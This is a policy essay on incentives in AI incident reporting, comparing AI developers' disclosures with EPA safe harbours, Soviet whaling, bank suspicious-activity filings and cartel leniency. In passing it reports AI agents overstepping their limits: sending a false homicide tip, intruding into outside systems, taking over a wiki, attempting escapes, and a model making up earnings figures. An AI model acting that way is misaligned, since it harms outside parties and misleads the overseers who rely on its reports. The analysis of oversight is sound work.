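Anthropic's experience in October resembled that of Coors. When Anthropic reported what its transcript search had found, the White House demanded immediate reporting and the Philadelphia police publicly rebuked the company. A developer that had not searched its old transcripts would have avoided both.

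If a reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, as California's does, the company has more reason not to look. A law could instead count from the day a competent monitor would have found the incident. Companies and regulators would argue about that date, but a company could no longer delay its deadline by ignoring its logs.

### Late detection and late disclosure

A long gap between an incident and its announcement may mean that the company kept quiet or that it didn't know about the incident. Hoefer therefore distinguishes when an incident occurred, when the company detected it, and when the company notified those affected. The Philadelphia tip is one of the few AI incidents with a public record of all three dates.

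According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the model sent the tip late on the evening of 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and stopped the automated testing process that had produced it. The company notified the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery.

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to Anthropic's report, as quoted by The Pulse of NH. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Nearly all of that delay was in detection. Taking nine days to report would have met California's 15-day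 deadline but missed New York's 72-hour deadline, had either law covered the incident.

The police did not know that a model had written the tip until Anthropic told them, so the chance of exposure was probably low. Anthropic may have expected to lose little by disclosing an incident that had done hardly any damage. It may also have had a lot to lose from a cover-up, because it presents itself as careful about safety and filed for a public share offering later that month. Outsiders can't tell which mattered more, and one voluntary report is weak evidence of how the company would treat a more damaging incident.

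A company can also be slow to detect a problem but quick to respond to it. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and were using its models outside their assigned work. They had had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. This incident involved people misusing a model rather than a model escaping its limits, but the company would have looked very prompt under a deadline that ran from discovery.

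Investigators can tell late detection from late disclosure by asking what the company recorded and who read it. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its models' intrusions into outside systems, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone at the company or at Irregular, a security firm, had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before 23 July. It also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and whose job it was to review them. The failure was one of detection if nobody read the logs, and of disclosure if someone saw the traffic and said nothing. The office complained that Anthropic's previous reply had not addressed the question about activity before that date.

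OpenAI's handling of the wiki takeover is a clearer example of non-disclosure, since the company has explained why it chose not to announce the takeover. It said the behaviour resembled earlier cases and was not a security incident. These reasons may have been sincere, but they also show how a company can leave an incident out of its reports without admitting to itself that it is hiding anything.

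The broadest figures on delay come from Manifold Security, an AI security vendor that keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 incidents as of 30 October, all from July 2025 to September 2026, and that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them.

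Manifold sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its figure also starts from the agent's first action, so it includes delays in detection as well as disclosure. By that measure, the Philadelphia tip would be slightly worse than average, although Anthropic notified the police nine days after finding it.

More importantly, the ledger can include only incidents that have become public. If another 59 incidents remain hidden, companies have disclosed only about a quarter of the total within 70 days. Nobody outside the companies knows how many remain hidden, so we can't use the median to estimate how long a typical incident stays secret.

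Companies may also disclose an incident but leave out much of what happened. Manifold found that only 24% of the incidents had a full account of the root cause, and 12% had the exact model and version. A company might omit these details because it is still investigating, or because they would help a rival or a plaintiff. A vague report keeps L down and still adds one to the tally, but it does little to help another developer prevent the same failure.

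### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces or removes the penalty for a party that reports promptly and in full. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced one for polluters in 1995, and its record is one of the better guides to what such a rule achieves. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, set out the terms. The EPA waived the punitive part of a fine completely if the company:

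- found the violation through a systematic audit;
- disclosed it within 21 days, before the government or a plaintiff forced its hand;
- corrected it within 60 days and took steps to stop it happening again;
- cooperated with the agency throughout.

Under the EPA's policy, a company that found a violation without looking for it could still have 75% of the punitive part of its fine waived, so the policy gave an extra reward for looking. The EPA still collected the part of the fine that recovered what the company had gained by breaking the rule. The policy excluded repeated violations and those that had caused or might cause serious harm.

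By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the EPA's self-disclosure policy, and the EPA cited these totals as proof of its success. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the case files and found that failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations disclosed under the policy, compared with 17.0% of those the EPA found through its standard enforcement. In one case, the telephone company GTE had 511 violations for failing to notify the authorities of batteries containing sulphuric acid.

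A paperwork violation can be serious if it conceals a large store of dangerous chemicals, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines before any reduction. By this measure too, the self-reported violations seemed milder. This is partly because the policy excluded violations involving serious harm. But companies also had a reason not to report serious violations, since these are the most likely to lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, and the policy gave no protection against either.

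An AI safe harbour with similar terms might therefore produce many reports about small matters. Those reports would still be useful as early warnings, but their number would not measure how much the public knows about serious incidents.

Critics object that safe harbours excuse harm. The EPA made this complaint about states that went further than it had. Some state laws kept companies' environmental audits out of court, and some gave immunity to companies that reported and corrected their violations. The agency called such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that adopted them.

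In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a safe harbour does not make it cheaper to break the rule if the reduced penalty equals the average cost of hiding. This partly answers the critics, but they are right about more generous schemes. If a company that reports pays nothing, not even compensation to the people it harmed, it can do damage for free. A safe harbour could avoid this by waiving the fine but letting victims sue, and by withdrawing protection from companies that knew of a danger and carried on anyway.

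The victims' lawsuits are part of L, so a company that has done serious damage would still have a strong reason to keep quiet. Confidential reports would reduce L, but the other parties to an agreement would learn less about whether a rival was keeping its word. Excluding serious harm, as the EPA did, satisfies the critics but loses the reports that matter most. No arrangement produces candid reports of serious incidents, full compensation and full publicity at once. For serious incidents, raising the chance of exposure looks more promising than offering a bigger discount.

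Several of GovAI's other recommendations would raise that chance. The brief calls for more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer and for rules on which data developers must preserve. It would also extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. California officials said, for example, that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

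GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. These investigations could work against its safe harbours if investigators learned of incidents mainly from companies' own reports, because a company could then avoid an investigation by not reporting. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, by contrast, reporting spares a party from examination. To avoid discouraging reports, investigators would have to pursue serious incidents just as vigorously when they hear about them from a victim or a researcher.

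### Soviet whaling

International whaling is a well-documented example of what happens when a party files false reports for many years and hardly anyone checks them. No AI agreement has lasted long enough to show this.

In 1946, 15 nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling. Under the convention, the International Whaling Commission limited catches and seasons, protected some species, and banned the killing of undersized whales and of females nursing calves. Whalers had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of the whales they killed. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, found that self-reporting was the convention's only mechanism for reporting infractions, so a country had no formal way to report another's.

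The Soviet Union signed the convention and began whaling illegally in 1948, the year it took effect. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales in all and failed to report 178,726 of them, about a third. The overall proportion understates how misleading the reports were, because the fleets mostly hid the catches that broke the rules. The figures for the Antarctic between 1946 and 1986 show this:

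| Species | Reported | Killed (estimate) | Reported as a share of killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern right whale | 4 | 3,368 | 0.1% |
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 6% |
| Blue and pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 28% |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 56% |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 64% |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 118% |

Catching right whales was banned throughout, and the IWC restricted humpback catches before banning them in 1963. The fleets even reported more fin whales than they killed, for reasons that remain unclear. An AI developer's count could mislead in the same way if it included 90% of the company's incidents but left out the most serious 10%.

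The whalers had strong reasons to break the rules. The state set production targets without regard to how many whales were left, and often raised them to the previous year's catch. Crews that met their targets earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary. In 1966, 73% of one North Pacific fleet's catch broke the rules, and the fleet still missed its target. Moscow sometimes sent contradictory orders, and the fleets generally put the production target first. In 1968 the same North Pacific fleet received two telegrams at the same time, one condemning illegal catches and the other suggesting that it add 12,000 tons to its planned output.

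The Soviet Union placed its own inspectors on its whaling ships. *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, by Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, reports that the inspectors, with occasional exceptions, worked mainly to help the fleets meet their targets and routinely ignored illegal catches. An internal compliance team at an AI company could face similar pressure if its managers' bonuses depended on a launch date.

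False reports also led the IWC to make bad rules. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but reported most of them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift some of the hunting to the smaller females, which the Soviet fleets had already severely depleted. In the Southern Hemisphere, two Soviet fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close because too few whales were left to catch.

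Other whaling nations suspected that the Soviet Union was misreporting its catch. It ran four Antarctic fleets when two could easily have filled its quota, and its catch data did not match the pattern in other countries' data. But Norway, for one, feared that an open accusation would drive the Soviet Union out of the agreement, and nobody raised a formal objection at the IWC. In terms of the model, the Soviet government faced almost no chance of exposure and little penalty if it was exposed. AI developers are more likely to be exposed because their victims keep their own logs and their employees can resign and talk, whereas Soviet law made it a crime to reveal the true catch reports.

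Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but none sailed until 1972. The Soviet delegation contributed to the delay by insisting at various times that other countries rejoin the convention first, that observers on its ships come only from communist countries, and that its share of the catch be renegotiated. Soviet officials had a secret report from the early 1960s estimating that 60% of the whales their fleets took in the Antarctic were killed in violation of the rules, and that the fleets would lose all of that illegal catch if observers came aboard.

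Large-scale unrestricted catches stopped once the observers arrived. The season before, the Soviet fleets had taken more than twice their Antarctic quota. The observers were probably a major reason for the change, but not the only one. Many whale populations had collapsed by then, and in 1972 the IWC also began setting a separate Antarctic limit for each species instead of one limit covering several.

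Soviet crews still killed at least 17 blue whales illegally in the first year of the observer scheme, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. When a catcher boat caught a forbidden whale, its crew radioed the factory ship so that the crew there could distract the observer for the half hour it took to cut up the whale. Japan and the Soviet Union had agreed to place observers on each other's fleets, and Ivashchenko and Clapham found that the Japanese observers knew about and went along with at least some of the illegal catches. The Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan at the time.

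The true numbers emerged only after the Cold War. NOAA Fisheries recounts that in 1993 Alexei Yablokov, a science adviser to Boris Yeltsin, told the American biologist Robert Brownell that the Soviet Union had under-reported its catches. Brownell asked former Soviet whale biologists to help reconstruct the real figures. Several had taken considerable personal risks to preserve the data, according to the foreword to a memoir by Berzin, one of the biologists. Men who had led the illegal whaling destroyed much of the other data.

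The Soviet catch record for the North Pacific took longest to correct. In *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell used newly discovered industry reports to calculate that at least 190,183 whales were killed there between 1948 and 1979, compared with the 169,638 reported. They had no true sperm whale data for some years and had to estimate those catches. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data AI developers must preserve, which would reduce the risk of similar gaps.

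## Why a company may report too much

A company can also distort a count by reporting too much. It may report every doubtful event to avoid being punished for leaving one out. It may publicise incidents to show how powerful its models are, or how closely its staff watch them. Or it may use its own incidents to argue for rules that would hold back its competitors. In all of these cases, every report could be true and the count could still mislead the reader.

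### Defensive filing by banks

Since 1996, US banks have filed "suspicious activity reports" with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which passes them to investigators. The government left "suspicious" vague so that criminals couldn't plan around a fixed rule. It can fine a bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but it doesn't fine a bank for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what banks do under these incentives.

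In his model, a bank checks a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering. The government can't see the signal. It sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. Let q be the chance that an innocent-looking transaction is really laundering, I the chance that investigators uncover laundering that nobody reported, F the fine, and c the cost of filing a report. The bank will report even the innocent-looking transaction if

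**q × I × F > c**

Suppose q is 1%, I is 10% and a report costs $100. Not reporting a transaction then costs the bank a thousandth of the fine on average, so the bank reports every transaction if the fine is above $100,000. Investigators then learn nothing from the reports. In the model, prosecutions first rise with the fine, because banks won't check transactions without some penalty. If the fine goes too high, prosecutions fall back to what they would be if banks filed nothing, even though the banks have paid for checking and filing.

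Takáts proposes lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee matters most when reporting costs the bank much less than monitoring, because any fine big enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole. He also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate harder and a smaller fine will give the bank the same incentive.

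His data fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks seemed to be filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

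These are national totals over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, such as a shift to terrorism after 2001. More detailed evidence from Italy is more favorable to enforcement. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. That is compatible with the model if Italian banks were still under-reporting before the inspections. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues nevertheless describe excessive reporting as a crucial shortcoming that any anti-laundering system must fix.

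AI developers could file defensively even more easily than banks. A bank employee needs half an hour to three hours to complete a report, but a developer could forward its monitors' flags automatically, with almost no effort. The Super Intelligence Force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag incidents, according to Hoefer. If that process is vague about what triggers a report and imposes a large penalty for failing to report, a cautious lawyer will tell the company to report everything.

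Heavy penalties for concealment work well when a company knows it is hiding a serious incident, but when it isn't sure whether an event counts, they lead it to file reports just to protect itself. A law could reserve heavy penalties for concealing serious incidents the company knew about, and treat honest misjudgements of borderline events much more lightly.

### What an agency can reach with 50 examinations

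Suppose an agency can properly examine 50 reports a year, and AI developers have 30 serious events. It picks the reports at random.

| | Selective reporting | Defensive reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 60 | 3,000 |
| Serious events among them | 27 | 30 |
| Serious events the agency reaches, on average | about 22 | half of one |

When companies report defensively, they include the three serious events they would otherwise have left out. But the agency would now have to examine 2,250 reports to find as many serious events as before.

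A sensible agency would ask companies to grade each report by severity and start with the most severe, rather than pick at random. If the top grade held 60 reports, 27 of them about serious events, the agency would again reach about 22 of the serious ones, and it would have the other 2,940 reports on file to search later.

Companies grade the severity of their own reports, so a company that wants to hide a serious event can report it on time, grade it as minor and expect that nobody will read the report. If the agency examines only the 50 reports in the top grade, and five of them concern serious events, it finds those five and misses any that were graded lower. Triage therefore gives companies back much of the discretion over disclosure that the duty to report everything had removed.

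If the agency moved ten of its 50 examinations to randomly chosen reports in the lower grades, it would have roughly a one-in-twelve chance of finding any of the 25 buried events. It would do better to set the grades itself, from facts that each report must contain: whether the agent reached an outside system, how many it entered, and how long it ran after the first alert. Software could sort 3,000 reports on those facts, and a false answer is easier to punish than an opinion that understates severity.

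### China's fish catches

Banks over-report to avoid a penalty, whereas local fisheries officials in China did it because growth helped their careers. China's reported sea catch rose steeply from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, and Watson, Pang and Pauly (2001) concluded in *The Marine Fisheries of China* that much of this growth came from local officials reporting convenient numbers. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles the world's catch statistics from its members' own figures, and it could not verify them even when it suspected they were wrong, according to The Irish Times' *Something fishy about the figures*.

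Science News' *Fishy data hid decline in global catch* explains how Watson and Pauly checked the reported catches. They estimated the catch in 176,000 cells of ocean, each half a degree across, and worked out how it depended on depth, surface temperature and plant growth. Their equation gave reasonable results for most of the world, but its estimates near China were repeatedly below the reported catch. They put the 1999 catch in China's exclusive economic zone at barely half the official figure. The reported catches implied that China's coastal waters were nearly as productive as those off Peru, where cold water rising from the deep feeds one of the world's richest fisheries.

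One country's inflated fish catch figures were enough to mislead everyone else about the world trend. China's waters cover about 1% of the world's water surface, but they accounted for 40% of the gap between reported and corrected catches, according to Down To Earth's *Fishy depictions*. Official figures showed the world catch growing gradually, but the corrected figures showed that it had been falling since 1988.

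The correction relied on evidence that the officials hadn't produced and couldn't adjust. Watson and colleagues also pointed to the poor state of China's coastal ecosystems and to inflated figures in other branches of food production. China's central government also doubted the figures, and in 1998 it introduced a "zero growth" policy to curb local over-reporting. This removed the reward for inflating the catch, but an official can report zero growth without counting the fish any more carefully, and the true catch is still only estimated.

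An AI company could create the same incentive by paying its monitoring team according to how many incidents it finds. A government could also create it by praising whichever company filed the most reports. The count would then rise even if the agents behaved as before and the monitoring was no better.

### The claim that AI companies advertise danger

Some critics think AI companies already gain commercially from publicising what their models do wrong, because danger makes a product sound powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes this argument about warnings of human extinction. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, extends it to stories of "rogue" agents, which he thinks generate press and impress potential investors. The opinion piece *AI doomsaying*, in Mint, uses the Hugging Face attack as an example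 and argues that the companies want buyers for their "upcoming trillion-dollar public listings".

A related complaint is that warnings of future catastrophe distract from present harm. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes the linguist Emily Bender calling the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental destruction and labour exploitation.

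Others suspect that the companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, as saying that they were "creating a wall or a moat" and "using the safety as the reason". Rules could plausibly have this effect, since an audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $40 billion, and 20% for one that earns $100 million. But legislators can exempt small companies, as California already does with its fines.

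The critics disagree about what the companies want. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns and thinks the danger is real, told the same reporters that the talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" political will. The companies were offering to set their own auditing parameters and choose their own evaluators, and Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal centre that tests AI models, noted that they were not asking for more oversight from the centre. This looks more like an attempt to prevent strict rules than an attempt to impose them on competitors.

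### What the disclosures have cost

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that the companies' leaders were worried about AI risk long before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. People with no stake in the companies worry too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent.

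This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear to sell shares, but it has less bearing on incident reports. Amodei can sincerely fear extinction while his staff pick the most striking incidents to write up, or describe them in the most striking way.

For incident reports, it is more useful to look at what happened to the companies afterwards. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and its spokesperson cited the pause as evidence of good faith. The Philadelphia police rebuked Anthropic. *Profitable Panic*, a newsletter commentary that takes the critics' side, lists a Federal Trade Commission probe of both companies, a California subpoena to OpenAI and a Senate bill on AI agents, all from around the same time. The timing alone doesn't show that the companies' disclosures caused the probe, the subpoena or the bill.

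The costs were also limited. OpenAI kept all its commercial products running during the pause, the newsletter points out, and its executive Mark Chen said that the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot". Withholding a release can also have some promotional value. In April, Anthropic released Mythos to only a few vetted companies, which presumably cost it sales but also publicized the model's skill at finding security flaws. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous. When it did release the model, the only result was more curiosity about what OpenAI was building, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*.

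Some of the most alarming stories came from outsiders. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Transluce, an evaluation lab, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI could later influence how people understood these events, but it didn't choose to announce them for publicity.

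### Telling candour from promotion

One check is whether a report includes details that make the model look less impressive. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI for telling a much-repeated story about GPT-4 in its system card without mentioning the human prompts and interventions. Readers came away thinking the model had done more by itself than it had. Anthropic did better in reporting the escape attempts by Opus 5.5, because it explained that the tasks could not be solved any other way.

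An auditor with access to a company's internal records could also test how it selects incidents. Suppose the records show 20 ingenious escapes and 20 stupid blunders, such as deleting the wrong files. A company that published 18 of the escapes and two of the blunders would be advertising its models' abilities, even if every report was accurate. Publishing similar shares of both would suggest candour. OpenAI's six cases in September included an unflattering one, in which a model made up earnings figures it couldn't find.

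A company's support for a rule is stronger evidence of good faith if the rule would burden the company more than its competitors. Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else is some evidence of good faith. Supporting a public body that picked the evaluators would be better evidence, because Anthropic would then lose control over who examined it.

Timing is much weaker evidence. Anthropic made its October disclosures shortly before its share filing, which could reflect an ulterior motive or the legal reason a company has to be open about its risks when it is about to sell shares.

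A company can gain from a completely true report. Anthropic might have disclosed the Philadelphia tip only to look vigilant, and the tip would still have been real. A suspected motive is a good reason to ask for the logs and check for omissions, but evidence is needed to determine whether the report is false.

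## Reports about rivals

A developer that suspects a competitor of breaking an agreement has to judge from outside. It can gather good evidence about models already on sale, but very little about training and internal use, which matter most to a pacing agreement.

### What a rival can see

A released model is the easiest thing to check. A competitor can buy access, run thousands of test questions and compare the answers with what the developer promised. It can also check the model's system card against the developer's published safety rules. Anyone else can repeat these checks, so an accusation based on them doesn't require much trust in the accuser.

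A developer also sees the traffic that reaches its own systems. Its logs record which accounts sent which requests, how they paid and where they connected from. A victim can therefore know about an attack before the attacker's developer does, as Hugging Face did in July. Identifying who is behind the traffic is harder, because an attacker can send it through other people's computers.

Hiring and purchases show what a rival is preparing to do. Companies advertise jobs, buy chips from suppliers who also serve their competitors, and need permits and grid connections for their data centres. This evidence shows a company's capacity, but a pacing agreement would limit how the company uses it. If a company with 100,000 chips promised to train its next model on no more than 40,000, a rival that had counted every chip still couldn't tell whether the company was using 40,000 or 70,000.

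Talk among staff can reveal more about what happens inside a rival company, because researchers change employers and have friends at other companies. But what they pass on is second-hand, and repeating it may break a confidentiality agreement. A rumour is a fair reason to ask an inspector to look, but it is poor evidence for a public accusation.

Rivals may see no sign of a breach in internal training or use. Suppose an agreement requires an auditor to clear a new model before the company uses it to design the next one. A company can break this rule without releasing anything, attacking anyone or buying extra hardware. Its next model may come out a few months early, but better engineering could also explain that. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, no competitor could have tested the internal research model that most of them ran on, or known how it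 behaved.

### When an accusation pays

A company that truthfully reports a rival's violation can help enforce an agreement, because the rival may have to stop and the companies that complied are then no longer at a disadvantage. A company can also do similar damage to an innocent competitor by making a false report. If two companies have both broken the rules, each may benefit from not reporting the other.

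A simple calculation shows when each of these pays. Let V be what the accuser gains if others accept the accusation, and K what it loses in credibility and legal costs if they reject it. Let R be the cost of retaliation, which the accuser suffers either way, and a the chance that others accept the accusation. The company gains by accusing if

**a × V > (1 − a) × K + R**

Suppose V is $40 million and K is $20 million. Competent investigators would uphold 80% of true accusations and 10% of false ones. If nobody investigates, the public believes half of all accusations, whether or not they are true. The table shows the accuser's average gain or loss.

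| | No retaliation | Retaliation costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| True report, with investigators | +$28 million | +$8 million |
| False report, with investigators | −$14 million | −$34 million |
| True or false report, no investigators | +$10 million | −$10 million |

Without investigators, a company gains as much from a false accusation as from a true one. A company that doesn't fear retaliation therefore profits from accusing innocent rivals, and one that does fear it stays silent even about guilty ones. Investigators improve both situations, but a company still loses money by making a true report if retaliation costs it more than $28 million.

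The accused company could retaliate by revealing the accuser's own breaches, cutting off the accuser's access to a model or suing it. Two companies with a lot to hide therefore have good reason not to report each other. A party that isn't cheating can also stay silent for a long time about one that is, as Norway did about Soviet whaling.

Companies may also wait for someone else to report a breach. If one signatory's breach costs each of the other five $10 million, exposing it is worth $50 million to those five combined, but the company that exposes it gains only $10 million and bears all the retaliation. Confidential reports to an investigator would help, as long as the accused company couldn't guess who had made them.

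### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities face a similar silence from cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or limit output. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member that confesses before an investigation begins, if it meets certain conditions. Later confessors can still be prosecuted, so each member has a reason to confess first.

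Unlike an ordinary safe harbour, leniency makes each company afraid that its partners will confess first. If a company faces a $100 million fine and a 10% chance that the authority will uncover the cartel unaided, its expected fine for keeping quiet is $10 million. If it also thinks there is a 30% chance that another member will confess, the overall chance of exposure rises to 37% and the expected fine to $37 million.

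In a case close to the AI proposals, carmakers in Europe worked together legitimately on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The agreement cost them about $1 billion in fines, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel to the European Commission, paid nothing.

The effect of leniency on detection is hard to measure because nobody knows how many cartels remain secret. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated it from the timing of cartel discoveries by US authorities over 20 years. If leniency helps authorities find cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also discourages companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level. Miller found this pattern, and estimated that the 1993 leniency policy raised the detection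 rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%.

Those estimates depend on his model of how cartels form and break up, and the European evidence is weaker. *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (Brenner, 2009) found that the EU's 1996 programme shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no clear sign that it discouraged cartels.

Leniency works against cartels because members know about each other's offence and often hold evidence of it. A developer that secretly trains too large a model has no rival that took part and could confess. But it may have helpers, such as a cloud provider or a testing contractor, and immunity for them could be more useful than immunity for other developers.

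Leniency could also lead companies that have kept quiet about each other's breaches to report them. An agreement might waive the penalty for the first company that admits breaching a term and supplies evidence that another party breached it too. The other party could no longer threaten to reveal a breach that the accuser had already admitted. Without the evidence requirement, companies would add baseless accusations to their confessions to earn the waiver.

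### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated in reporting on each other. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings in August.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 reasoning model did well. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which reduced their false answers but made them less useful. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's findings by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which it had released after the tests.

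Other researchers could check much of this by asking the same models similar questions, although they would need the same relaxed safeguards to repeat the tests exactly. The exercise tested how models behave, so it could not show whether either company had broken a rule in training. Each company also knew that the other would publish a report on it, which may have encouraged fairness but could equally have encouraged leniency.

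That access also depended on goodwill. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using Anthropic's coding tools, and OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. However, an agreement that relied on such tests would need to stop a company from withdrawing access when it disliked the results.

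### Anthropic's count of copied answers

A much more hostile report, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said they did this for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic complained that these companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

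| Accused developer | Exchanges attributed to it | Main evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request data that Anthropic traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data and technical infrastructure; timing that matched its product plans |

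MiniMax therefore accounted for almost 80% of the total, while DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three, accounted for about 1%. The number of accounts is a poor measure of each company's activity because the companies reached Claude through resellers that mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that, in some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not publish the logs, so outsiders can judge whether its reasoning is plausible but cannot check whether it named the right companies. The logs are also better evidence of who sent the prompts than of how the answers were used. The repeated prompts suggest that someone was collecting training data, but only the accused companies' training records could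 show that they used it.

Other American developers made similar claims. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' answers, according to Just Security. This gives Anthropic's claims some support, although OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. Anthropic used its own findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back the companies it was accusing.

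In July the White House took up the accusation against Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot replied that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Moonshot was disputing the reason for K3's performance, but its reply doesn't settle whether it also ran the accounts Anthropic had counted.

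In September, after several US agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation, China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also called distillation a common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The US treasury secretary had already raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers, and the ministry promised countermeasures. A company deciding whether to report a foreign rival may have to consider the risk of retaliation against its whole industry.

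### The claim that OpenAI broke SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group relied on public documents that any rival developer could also have used.

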